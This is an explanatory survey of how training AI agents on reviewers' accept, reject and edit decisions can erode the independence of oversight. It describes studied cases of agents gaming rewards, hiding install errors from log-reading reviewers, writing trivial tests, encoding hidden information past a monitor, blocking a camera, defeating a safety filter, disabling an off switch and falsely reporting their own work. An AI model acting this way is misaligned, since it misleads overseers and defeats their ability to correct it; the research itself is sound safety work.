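# Training AI agents on their reviewers' corrections, and what it does to the independence of oversight

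## How a reviewer's decision becomes training data

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks in several steps using tools, for example to search files, run commands or edit documents. Users often review an agent's work before it takes effect, and accept, reject or edit it. The company behind the agent can collect these decisions and train the agent on them so that later versions need less correcting. The same decisions also keep out bad work and, over time, give some idea of how far the agent deserves trust. It is an open question how well they still do this once the agent has been trained on them.

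The arrangement is easiest to see in software development, where a developer asks a coding agent to change a program. The agent reads the relevant files, writes the change and presents it. The developer commits it (saves it into the project's permanent history), rewrites parts of it before committing it, or discards it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 such sessions from open-source developers who had opted in to logging. The developers committed about 59% of the code that the agents wrote. In half of all turns, they corrected the agent, reported a failure or interrupted it.

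Companies have begun to train on this feedback. GitHub, which makes the coding assistant Copilot, announced that from 24 April 2026 it would train on the outputs that individual users accept or modify, among other data, unless they opt out. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) exempts accounts that belong to organisations. GitHub says that earlier training on data from Microsoft employees raised acceptance rates in multiple languages. It therefore uses acceptance both as training data and as evidence that the training worked.

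A reviewer's decision can become training data only if the software records it. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched the chat logs of 20,574 coding sessions for failures, but could find only those that a developer had objected to in the chat. Chat logs don't show when a developer silently discards an output or fixes the code by hand. A product that monitors the editor can record those actions, but neither kind of log includes faults that nobody noticed.

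### Two roles for one person

The developer in this arrangement both checks the agent's changes and supplies its training signal. Checking keeps faulty changes out, and the number of rejections over some weeks gives a rough estimate of how often the agent goes wrong. A team might consult that estimate before letting the agent commit changes without asking. Each decision also pushes the next version of the agent towards whatever this developer accepts.

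In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace the overlap to separate traditions that have merged in agent products. Humans were put in the loop to prevent harm in aviation and to produce data in machine learning. They add that the person who oversees the agent is usually also its user, and wants the task finished.

### Reinforcement learning, reward hacking and Goodhart's law

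In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward after it acts, and the training procedure adjusts its policy so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The policy is the learned rule the agent uses to choose what to do in each situation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from people's judgements, often through a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer.

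A reward is nearly always a stand-in, or proxy, for what the designers want. Reward hacking is scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues train a coding model on its users' reactions. They give the example of a model that learns to split code into artificially small functions to game a complexity metric.

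The first formal definition came from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Write *J* for the total reward that a policy can expect to earn. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

*J*_proxy(π) < *J*_proxy(π′) while *J*_true(π) > *J*_true(π′).

In other words, the proxy ranks some pair of policies the wrong way round. The paper's example is a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about three rooms but rewards it only for cleaning the attic. A robot that cleans only the attic scores higher than one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, even though the owner would prefer the latter. Rewarding both the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no such reversal can then occur. Such safe proxies are rare, and when all policies are compared, including those that act partly at random, no proxy is safe unless either it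 or the true reward is constant.

Reward hacking is a case of Goodhart's law, usually worded "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law. The mildest, regressional Goodhart, can occur without an adversary, wherever the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, as when a coach picks basketball players by height alone. For language models, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to the way training compresses complex human aims into a single score, so that a valid proof and a fabricated one may score the same.

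### What one edit contains

An edit carries more information than a yes or a no. Suppose the developer asks for a function that lists a customer's ten latest orders, and the agent writes one that sorts the orders the wrong way. The developer reverses the sort, renames a variable out of preference, and commits the code. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) points out that this one edit yields three training signals that researchers usually study separately.

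Each correction provides a request with its context (*x*), the agent's version (*y*) and the developer's version (*y′*). Training can treat *y′* as a corrected answer and raise the probability that the agent produces it when given *x*. It can also treat the pair as a preference for *y′* over *y*, which doesn't require *y′* to be perfect. Finally, it can try to reduce the distance between the two texts, which Misra and colleagues measure by counting the small pieces of text that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn *y* into *y′*. The distance is zero when the user leaves the output untouched.

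In their analysis, each signal has a different weakness. Imitation works less well when users correct only some of the errors, because the agent then copies partly corrected text. Learning from preferences can handle partial corrections, but the data must cover the range of outputs that the trained agent might produce. Learning from edit cost works best when the cost follows a simple function. Edit cost also measures how much the text changed rather than how important the change was, so reversing the sort order may count as one changed word and renaming the variable as eight.

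Misra and colleagues tested imitation and preference learning on summaries and emails, using a language model to simulate the user. An untrained agent's summaries needed edits amounting to about 95% of their length. Imitation cut this to 54% when the simulated user had edited thoroughly in the training data, but only to 93% when it had fixed a few things at a time. Preference learning raised the figure to 108% in the thorough case and lowered it to 83% in the partial one. Combining the two objectives brought the figures down to 21% and 36%. On emails, preference learning alone did best. Misra and colleagues did not test the cost signal because it was hard to implement. Simulated users and office prose differ from real developers and code, but the gains are large, and they came from data that users would have produced anyway.

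Suppose the orders function has a second fault that the developer does not notice: it lacks a permission check, so any customer can read another customer's orders. The omission is in both *y* and *y′*, so imitation trains the agent to leave the check out again. The preference contains no information about the fault, since both texts share it, and the cost signal does not penalize it. The paper's guarantees do not help either. Misra and colleagues define the best policy as the one whose users are expected to edit least, with a penalty for straying from the original model, so an omission that no user ever repairs does not count against the agent.

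### Changing the weights or keeping notes

In the methods described so far, a correction changes the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its output. The change can affect everyone who uses the next version, and it is hard to trace a behavior back to the correction that produced it. The alternative is to leave the weights unchanged and store the correction as a note, which the software shows to the model when a similar task comes up.

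In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a remark such as "clean temporary files before finishing" into a rule with a stated scope and, where possible, an automatic check. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes VibeTrace, which compares an agent's steps before and after a user's intervention and uses the difference to write a reusable skill. One such skill had the agent ask about visual style before building any web page.

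Agents follow notes unreliably. Zhou and colleagues tested six models on 29 preference checks taken from real coding sessions. The models complied with 31.6% of the preferences when they had no notes, 42.5% with a standard memory store, 55.0% with every rule in view, and 70.1% when the rules came with automatic checks. The advantage of notes is that a developer can read and delete them. But the choice between notes and weights matters less for the reviewer's independence than one might expect. Like a training example, a note records a fault that somebody noticed, so adding more notes will also fix the visible faults and leave the rest.

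### What "independent" can mean

A reviewer can be independent of the agent in one sense and not in another, and three senses need separate names.

Cases are selected independently when neither the agent nor its training determines which outputs get reviewed. A rejection rate describes only the reviewed outputs. If the developer reads only the changes that the agent marks as uncertain, the rejection rate will not include the agent's confident mistakes, however carefully the developer reads.

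Errors are independent when training has not concentrated the agent's remaining faults where the reviewer fails to see them. Without that independence, a reviewer's record of catching four in five bad changes last year doesn't reliably predict how many they will catch now, because it was measured on last year's faults. Software testing offers a partial analogy. *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (2026) compares bugs that testers found before release with bugs that surfaced afterwards. The escaped bugs had more varied and unstable profiles on standard code metrics, and in C and C++ programs they took more time and more complex changes to fix. So the faults a check misses can differ from those it catches, even without training. Wang and colleagues expect repeated training to make this worse, since a model and its evaluator can settle on shared blind spots as they adapt to each other.

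The mix of failures also seems to change in the chat logs. Tang and colleagues found that failures became less frequent over time, but two kinds grew as a share of the total: breaches of a developer's explicit constraints, and false reports by the agent about its own work. The data include only failures that a developer noticed, so we can't tell from them how unnoticed failures changed.

A reviewer's judgement is independent when the agent's outputs do not shift the reviewer's standards and attention. A reviewer can lose this independence without any training on corrections, because a long run of good work from the agent may be enough. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments in which people missed a larger share of the cases they were looking for when those cases were rare. In one study, where such cases made up 10% of the material,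 individuals missed more than half of them, and pooling more people's answers did not lower the miss rate. Training can then reinforce these lapses. Mitchell and colleagues describe a tired reviewer who approves a plan because its explanation reads fluently. The approval counts as a success, and the next version of the agent produces more explanations like it. Their position paper presents this loop as a possibility and offers no experiment demonstrating it.

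### A worked example

Errors can stop being independent while the other two senses of independence still hold. In this example, an agent produces 1,000 changes, of which 200 are bad. A developer reviews them all, rejects 160 of the bad ones, misses the other 40, and never rejects a good one. Training on these decisions replaces 150 bad changes of the kind the developer catches with good ones, but none of the kind the developer misses, because no decision marked those as wrong. The middle column below shows the result for the next 1,000 changes. The last column shows a worse outcome, in which training replaces the same 150 with bad changes that the developer misses.

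| | Before training | Visible faults repaired | Visible faults replaced by hidden ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good changes | 800 | 950 | 800 |
| Bad changes, rejected | 160 | 10 | 10 |
| Bad changes, approved | 40 | 40 | 190 |
| Approval rate | 84% | 99% | 99% |
| Bad changes as a share of all | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Share of bad changes caught | 80% | 20% | 5% |

In the middle column, the agent makes a quarter as many mistakes, and the developer has 150 more usable changes and far fewer to send back. But the share of bad changes caught has dropped from 80% to 20%, even though the developer has not changed and would still catch any of the old faults, and the agent has not tried to deceive anyone.

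After training, the rejection rate no longer tracks the error rate. Suppose a manager once measured the developer's catch rate at 80% and has since estimated the number of bad changes by dividing the number of rejections by 0.8. Before training, this correctly gives 200 bad changes per 1,000. Afterwards it gives between 12 and 13, when the true number is 50. An approval is also weaker evidence that a change is good. It used to cut the chance that a change was bad from 20% to 4.8%, and now cuts it from 5% to 4%. The same 40 bad changes per 1,000 still enter the project.

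The example assumes that the developer stays as attentive as before, which is optimistic. Bad changes have fallen from one in five to one in twenty, and the labelling experiments suggest that people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rarer. If the developer now caught only half of the ten visible faults, 45 bad changes would get through, which is more than before training, even though the agent now makes fewer bad changes.

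In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call Goodhart's law benign when the goal keeps improving while the proxy stops being informative about it, which is the pattern in the middle column. In their model, the proxy is *M* = *G* + *ξ*, the goal plus a discrepancy, and optimisation means looking only at cases where *M* exceeds a rising threshold *m*. If *G* and *ξ* are independent and normally distributed, with variances *a* and *b*, where *a* is the larger, the expected value of *G* grows like *m* · *a*/(*a* + *b*), while the correlation between *G* and *M* shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*. The developer's verdicts are not normally distributed, but quality still rises while the correlation between verdict and quality falls from 0.87 to 0.44. The benign result depends on extreme discrepancies being very rare. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example with a heavier-tailed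 discrepancy in which optimising the proxy drives the goal to its minimum.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as requiring a policy to do worse on the true goal than some base policy. By that definition, the agent in the middle column is not reward hacking either, because it does better than the agent before training. The approval rate is still a hackable proxy in the sense of Skalse and colleagues. If training had hidden all 160 visible faults and repaired none, the approval rate would have been 100%, higher than that of the agent that really improved.

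In the last column of the table, 190 bad changes enter the project, up from 40 before, yet the developer approves 99% of changes and rejects ten, the same as in the middle column. Approvals and rejections alone therefore cannot distinguish the two agents. Doing so requires information about the approved changes from a source other than the developer's verdicts.

Real logs have the same ambiguity. Baumann and colleagues found that 65% of the agent's output survived when it wrote nearly all of the committed code, against 56% when the developer and agent shared the writing. They note that the higher rate could reflect better-targeted code or lighter scrutiny. The agent-written commits also introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as the shared ones. I don't take that as proof of lighter scrutiny, since the two kinds of session may involve different work, but it is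 hard to reconcile with the idea that higher acceptance simply meant better code.

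## Theory: what an agent learns from being interrupted or corrected

Whether training repairs a fault or only hides it depends partly on how the learning algorithm treats a correction. The simplest correction to analyse is an interruption, in which a person stops the agent and makes it do something else.

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more important, so it has a larger reward. It rains half the time, and when it does, a worker shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the robot gets no reward for the trip. The reward function is correct and the worker only means to keep the robot dry, but the interruptions lower the average reward for going outside, so the robot may learn to stay in.

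In another of the paper's examples, an agent can stay where it is and earn 0.9 at every step, or follow a route that earns 1 at every step. Each step counts half as much as the one before, so the route is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, and staying put is worth 1.8. If a person interrupts the second step of the route at least half the time, forcing the agent into an action that earns nothing, the route is worth at most 1.75. An agent that treats the interruptions as part of the task will then stay put, and nobody will have a reason to interrupt it again.

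Orseau and Armstrong call an algorithm safely interruptible if interruptions during training do not change what it finally learns. Its policy must approach the one that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. Some interruptions must fail to take effect during training, because an agent that people always stop at the same point never learns what happens after it. Fewer and fewer interruptions fail as training continues.

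They compare two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep a table of values *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimate the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After a step that earns reward *r* and leads to state *s′*, each algorithm moves the old estimate towards a new target:

- Q-learning: *r* + γ · max over *a′* of *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)
- Sarsa: *r* + γ · *Q*(*s′*, *a′*), where *a′* is the action that the agent actually took next

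Here γ is the discount on later rewards. If a person forces a poor action in *s′*, Sarsa lowers its estimate of every step that leads there. Q-learning does not, because its target uses the best available action whether or not the agent got to take it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not, though Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if *a′* comes from the agent's own policy instead of from the person who interrupted. They leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly without a table of estimates, can also be made safely interruptible. Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses these methods.

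### Which algorithms respond to interventions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the result to any arrangement in which the action that happens can differ from the one the agent chose. The usual model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities *P*_S(*s′* | *s*, *a*) of moving from one state to another, a reward *R*(*s*, *a*) and the discount γ. Langlois and Everitt add one more element:

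*P*_A(*a* | π, *s*) = the probability that action *a* happens in state *s* when the agent's policy is π.

A Modified-Action Markov Decision Process includes a function, *P*_A, that gives the probability of each action actually being carried out. If nobody intervenes, *P*_A equals the agent's own policy. If a reviewer blocks certain commands, *P*_A assigns them zero probability. Because *P*_A depends on the agent's whole policy, the model also covers a reviewer who tests the agent elsewhere, or inspects its internals, before letting it proceed.

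An agent could gain reward by steering towards states in which the reviewer intervenes less, which Langlois and Everitt call an adversarial state incentive. It could also gain reward with a policy that does not trigger intervention, for example one that looks harmless on inspection. This is an adversarial policy incentive. By steering away from supervised states, the agent influences which cases are reviewed, which undermines their independent selection. A policy shaped to pass inspection undermines the independence of errors.

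Which incentives exist depends on what the algorithm optimises. Evolution strategies, which vary a policy at random and keep the changes that score well, look for the policy with the highest total reward in practice:

π = argmax E[*R*₀ + γ*R*₁ + γ²*R*₂ + … | π].

The expectation covers everything that happens, including the interventions, so both incentives are present. Q-learning instead solves the Bellman optimality equation:

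*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ · E[max over *a′* of *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)], with *s′* drawn from *P*_S(*s*, *a*).

*P*_A does not appear in this equation, so the solution is the same as in a world without interventions, and the agent has neither incentive. The same is true of Sarsa if its updates use the agent's own next action ("virtual" Sarsa). If the updates use the action that actually happened ("empirical" Sarsa), the agent accounts for future interventions but not for one on its current action, so it has only the state incentive.

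Langlois and Everitt tested all four algorithms on a small task with a flaw in its reward. The agent first chooses between a simulation and the real task. Doing the task properly earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent chooses the real task, a reviewer first runs its policy in the simulation and aborts the real task if the policy exploits the flaw there. The agent loses 3 points if the task is aborted. Every algorithm learned the same policy in each of 100 runs.

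| Algorithm | Incentives | Choice | Behavior in the simulation | Behavior in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Neither | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it; reviewer aborts |
| Virtual Sarsa | Neither | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it; reviewer aborts |
| Empirical Sarsa | State | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | Would exploit it |
| Evolution strategies | State and policy | Reality | Does the task properly | Exploits the flaw |

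Evolution strategies earned the most reward, and their policy passed the reviewer's check. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa scored poorly on their own reward, but Langlois and Everitt argue that they are the better choice because the reviewer can tell from their failures that something is wrong with the reward.

An agent that ignores interventions also ignores other changes to its actions. In one task, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. In another, it could disable its off switch to prevent interruptions. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky and left the switch alone, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky and disabled the switch. None of the four behaved well in both tasks, because each algorithm either accounts for changes to its actions or ignores them.

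The proofs apply to agents that store a separate value for every combination of state and action and try each combination infinitely often. Interventions can prevent an agent from trying every combination that often, and no language model learns this way. But the incentives also arise in other kinds of agents. Langlois and Everitt cite *Trial without Error* (2017), by Saunders and colleagues, in which a trained filter blocked an agent's dangerous actions and the agent learned to produce inputs that defeated the filter.

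### When the intervention is the reward

The guarantee for Q-learning assumes that *R*(*s*, *a*) is the same whether or not a reviewer would step in. This holds in Langlois and Everitt's model, where an intervention changes what happens but is not itself the reward. Training on corrections breaks the assumption. If a company scores each correction as −1, the probability of a correction becomes part of *R*(*s*, *a*), and through the Bellman equation the penalty also lowers the value of every earlier step that makes a correction more likely. Q-learning will therefore minimise corrections as it would any other penalty.

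Roboticists have done this deliberately, with good results. In *RLIF* (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback), Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) give a reward of −1 to the step just before a person intervenes and 0 to every other step. The usual alternative, a family of methods called DAgger, trains the agent to imitate what the person does after taking over. Luo and colleagues point out that people find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. For example, a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision gives a poor demonstration of driving but correctly identifies a situation to avoid.

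The simulations tested each method with experts of varying skill, on a scale where a good reference policy scores 100. In a hopping task with an expert who scored only about 15, RLIF reached 108, while a DAgger variant that imitates interventions reached 25. On a real robot arm with a human operator, RLIF learned to fit a peg into a tight hole with a 100% success rate after 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate.

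These results depend on when the person intervenes. In a walking task with a weak expert, RLIF scored 103 when the expert intervened on actions that a reference standard rated as poor, and 19 when the interventions came at random. In their theoretical analysis, Luo and colleagues bound the agent's shortfall by the shortfall of either the expert's own behavior or the standard the expert judges by, whichever is smaller, plus a term for the expert's tolerance of errors. An agent can therefore outperform an expert who does the task poorly but judges it well.

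An agent can learn to avoid interventions even without a reward of −1. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026), a simulated lunar lander received no penalty for interventions, but the software recorded each one as the end of the episode. The agent still learned to avoid them, and its success rate collapsed. No further reward can follow a true ending, so recording an interruption as one removes all the reward the agent might have received later. Pronovost and colleagues instead record that the data stop at that point, and include the estimated value of the next state in the update. Logging a coding agent's rejected change as the end of an episode can likewise act as a penalty.

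### Many policies can avoid correction

An agent that has learned to avoid corrections has not necessarily learned the task. Pronovost and colleagues describe the gap geometrically. Let φ(*s*, *a*) be the probability that the reviewer intervenes when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. A policy visits each combination of state and action with some frequency, and *d* denotes the full set of these frequencies, with later steps discounted. The expected amount of intervention is the average of φ weighted by *d*:

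*I*(*d*) = E[φ(*s*, *a*)], with (*s*, *a*) drawn from *d*.

The achievable values of *d* form a polytope, a solid with flat sides. Because *I* is linear in *d*, the policies with the fewest interventions occupy one face of the polytope, which may be a single corner. An algorithm whose only signal is the intervention scores every policy on this face equally.

Interventions are informative if the policies on the face also earn similar amounts of true reward. Pronovost and colleagues measure this by the largest difference in true reward between any two of them:

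sup ⟨*d* − *d′*, *r**⟩, with *d* and *d′* both on the face, where *r** is the true reward.

A small spread means interventions are highly informative. The face contains only the best policy if the reviewer stops every action that differs from the best one, but it contains many policies, some of which may be useless, if the reviewer stops only one bad action in one state. When the spread is at most ε, every policy on the face is within ε of the best one there. But if the face contains more than one policy, any fixed rule for choosing among them will choose wrongly for some possible true reward.

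The developer overlooks the missing permission check in the orders function, so omitting the check does not raise φ. An agent that omits the check can therefore lie on the same face as one that writes it.

In the lunar lander experiment, the simulated reviewer intervenes when the craft descends too fast near the ground. The craft can avoid interventions by landing gently or by staying away from the ground, and RLIF learned to stay away. Jackson and colleagues describe a similar outcome in a coding product, where the agent asked questions to avoid edits that might be penalized. Pronovost and colleagues trace RLIF's behavior to how it chooses among the policies on the face. Apart from avoiding interventions, the algorithm favors only variety in its actions. This amounts to a task reward of zero, so landing earns no more than hovering.

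Their remedy, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), keeps the agent close to a prior policy π₀, for example one trained on demonstrations. It maximises the expected discounted sum of

−φ(*s*, *a*) − ω · KL(π(*s*) ‖ π₀(*s*)),

where KL measures how far the new policy's choices depart from the prior's and ω sets the weight of that term. As ω shrinks towards zero, RIFT comes to choose, among the policies with the fewest interventions, one whose actions were likely under the prior. If the prior was roughly trying to land, so will the new policy. Pronovost and colleagues prove that the optimal policy under this objective never needs more intervention than the prior did. The penalty for straying from the original model in Misra and colleagues' analysis of edits does similar work.

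In the experiments, RIFT landed successfully where RLIF hovered, and it handled late or missed interventions far better. When the reviewer intervened promptly, RIFT succeeded in 99% of trials and RLIF in 62%. When each intervention came 32 time steps late, RIFT stayed at 99% and RLIF fell to 1%. When the reviewer missed 90% of the moments that called for intervention, RIFT succeeded in 99% of trials and RLIF in 45%.

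The last result concerns a reviewer who misses faults at random. Someone who misses nine faults in ten this way still penalises every kind of fault, only less often, and more data can make up for that. If the reviewer never recognises a certain kind of fault, φ is zero for it, and no amount of data will help. In the lander experiments, for example, when only horizontal measurements could trigger an intervention, RIFT's failures were crashes into the ground, which that rule did not cover.

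RIFT's results also depend on the prior policy. When Pronovost and colleagues built a prior from intervention signals alone, it succeeded in almost half of its trials, and further training with RIFT barely changed that rate. Likewise, an agent trained to stay close to a model that habitually omits permission checks will keep omitting them. All the reviewers in these experiments were simulated, so the success rates are weak evidence of how well the method would work with people.

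### Reviewers who see only part of what happened

Up to this point, the reviewer's decision has depended on what the agent actually did. Users of AI agents often see only a log or a summary. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback under this condition. Let *s* be the full sequence of events and *o* the part that the reviewer sees. The reviewer forms a belief *B*(*s* | *o*) about what may have happened, and tends to prefer the record with the higher expected value under that belief. The standard algorithm treats these preferences as judgements of the events themselves. If what the reviewer sees is a fixed function of the events, then with unlimited data the algorithm learns to maximise

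*G*_obs(*s*) = the sum over all *s′* of *B*(*s′* | *o*(*s*)) · *G*(*s′*),

where *G* is the true value. In other words, it maximises how good the events look to the reviewer.

In their main example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a toolkit for running computations on the graphics card. The reviewer sees only the log. If the CUDA installation fails, the log shows an error unless the agent has suppressed error messages. A log that does not mention CUDA could mean that the agent skipped this step or that it hid a failure. Let *p*_hide be the probability the reviewer assigns to a hidden failure.

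Suppose skipping the step is worth 0, a reported failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. The reviewer values a log with no mention of CUDA at −6 · *p*_hide, which is better than −5 whenever *p*_hide is below five sixths. A reviewer who strongly suspects a hidden failure may still reward hiding over reporting, although they would rate the hidden failure lowest if they could see it. In simulations of the example, Lang and colleagues found that the agent stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of suspicion their theory predicted.

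Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In a second example, the agent installs NumPy, a mathematics library, and a successful installation prints no message by default. The agent can turn on detailed logging, but the reviewer would rather not read it. If the reviewer assumes that silence means the agent skipped the step, training favors detailed logging anyway.

Lang and colleagues define both failures by comparison with a reference policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if the reviewer overestimates its results by more, on average, than the reference policy's, and it also looks better overall. It shows overjustification if the reviewer underestimates its results by less than the reference policy's, but the results are worse because the agent has put effort into making a good impression. They prove a theorem for cases where the events fully determine what the reviewer sees. If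 the policy that looks best to the reviewer looks better than the truly best policy but gets worse results, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to that policy. The proof does not require the agent to intend to deceive. Their argument also extends to direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model.

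If the algorithm were given the reviewer's beliefs, it could adjust for them. Lang and colleagues tried this in four variants of the two examples. The standard method found the best policy in none of them, and the adjusted method found it in three, though once by luck according to their own analysis. In the CUDA example, even exact knowledge of the beliefs would not reveal how much the reviewer minds suppressed errors, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed them. In practice, developers would also have to estimate each reviewer's beliefs, and nobody forms beliefs about every detail of a complex software system.

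### When the agent can affect what it learns to value

Lang and colleagues assume that the reviewer has fixed values and lacks only a complete view of events. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study an agent that acts while people are still teaching it what to value, so its actions can influence what they teach it.

They define two properties that would protect the learning process. A process is unriggable if the agent's choice of policy doesn't change the reward function it can expect to end up with. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced.

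The running example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer. Being a banker earns a reward of 10 and being a doctor earns 1. If the parents always agree, asking only reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child decides the answer by choosing whom to ask, and the process is riggable. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable because the choice of parent doesn't change the odds. The child can still influence it, though, because the choice determines the answer whenever the parents would disagree.

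This remaining influence can do harm. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that plays White or Black depending on a coin toss and is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the program can swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded for losing. Each reward remains equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the program still gains by swapping because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

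Riggable processes can lead an agent to choose actions that are certain to lose reward. If the child loses one point for asking the mother, it still asks her and ends with 9 as a banker, compared with 1 as a doctor after asking the father, even though the lost point lowers its score by either standard. An agent may also avoid asking. In a small simulated world, the agent could predict that both parents would say "doctor", but until it asked, its reward function remained an even mixture of the rewards for the two careers. It went straight for the banker's money without asking, which scored 4.9 under the mixed reward function and −0.1 under the correct one.

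Defining the reward counterfactually removes the agent's incentive to tamper with it. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes on a note an hour from now could write the note itself. It would gain nothing by doing so if the instruction referred to what the person would have written had the agent never been switched on. This standard is hard for a product to meet, because the company would need to know what its users would have wanted without the agent. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process which people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable".

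Training on deployment feedback is such a process, since each decision can change what the next version aims for. But their analysis assumes that the agent optimises over the whole course of learning. An agent has less reason to influence later decisions if a company trains it on each decision separately than if the company rewards it for the total over a long session. A developer can adjust the length of time over which training optimises.

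### Approval one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose reducing that length to a single step. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise its immediate reward plus all expected future rewards. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, chooses it to maximise

*r*^I(*s*, *a*) + *r*^A(*s*, *a*),

where *r*^I is the immediate reward and *r*^A is the approval of an overseer, meaning the person or model that supplies the reward. The overseer estimates how useful the action will be later on, without seeing what comes of it. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, because the overseer approves steps that contribute to them. But it gains nothing from a step whose only benefit is to make a later evaluation easier to pass.

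Farquhar and colleagues state this in terms of control incentives, which an agent has over anything it could control to increase its reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning creates these incentives over all later states and rewards, while MONA limits them to the current state, reward and approval. An agent trained with MONA may therefore still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

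Of the three experiments, the one closest to a coding product has a language model write tests for a programming task and then write code to pass them. A second model scores the tests on whether they are valid and correct, but not on whether they cover the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests that its code passed easily. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on high-quality tests that were not used in training. Training with MONA used exactly the same rewards, but the resulting model had a lower measured reward and wrote better code.

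In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on them from the rewritten text. Nationality predicted the correct answer perfectly by design. Ordinary training, unlike MONA, taught the model to encode nationality in ways that a monitor did not detect. The third experiment, in a simple grid world, allowed the agent to block a camera and collect a reward twice. The agent learned to do this under ordinary training but not under MONA.

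The protection disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval of the rewritten text on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The model being trained went back to encoding nationality, this time in the tone of its summaries. Approval must therefore reflect whether a step seems good before its outcome is known. A developer who accepts a change after running the program has already seen an outcome, so ordinary accept and reject decisions do not always meet this condition.

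An agent trained with MONA will also, almost by definition, earn less measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way, and it can't easily learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Leading players first took it for a blunder, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. Someone must also judge each step, although the grid world experiments suggest that MONA can still work when those judgements are quite inaccurate. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, for which they would first increase monitoring.

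MONA also does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could still write code that recognised each expected test and returned the stored answer. The missing permission check is also a single-step fault. The developer approves the change that lacks it, and MONA rewards that approval like any other.

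## Theory: when only some cases are reviewed

MONA needs an overseer to judge every step, and few products have one. A developer who works with a coding agent all day reads the changes that the agent marks as uncertain, and perhaps those that touch a delicate part of the program, but accepts most of the rest without reading them. The company training the agent then has verdicts only on the outputs that somebody chose to read.

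Statisticians say such data have selective labels, because the data contain the right answer only for cases that someone chose to examine. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term with the example of bail. A court can find out whether a defendant would return for the hearing only if the judge releases the defendant before trial.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, describe what a model learns from such records. Let *X* be the recorded facts of a case and *Y* the outcome, and let *D* = 1 if the human decision revealed the outcome. The court wants to know *P*(*Y* = 1 | *X*), but the records supply only

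*P*(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1),

which is the probability among similar defendants whom a judge also chose to release.

The gap affects some questions more than others. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with a small-loans company that wanted to compare a model with its loan officers. The company could check whether borrowers had repaid loans that officers granted and the model would have refused, but it had no repayment records for loans that officers refused and the model would have granted. Similarly, when a reviewer rejects a code change, nobody learns whether it would have worked.

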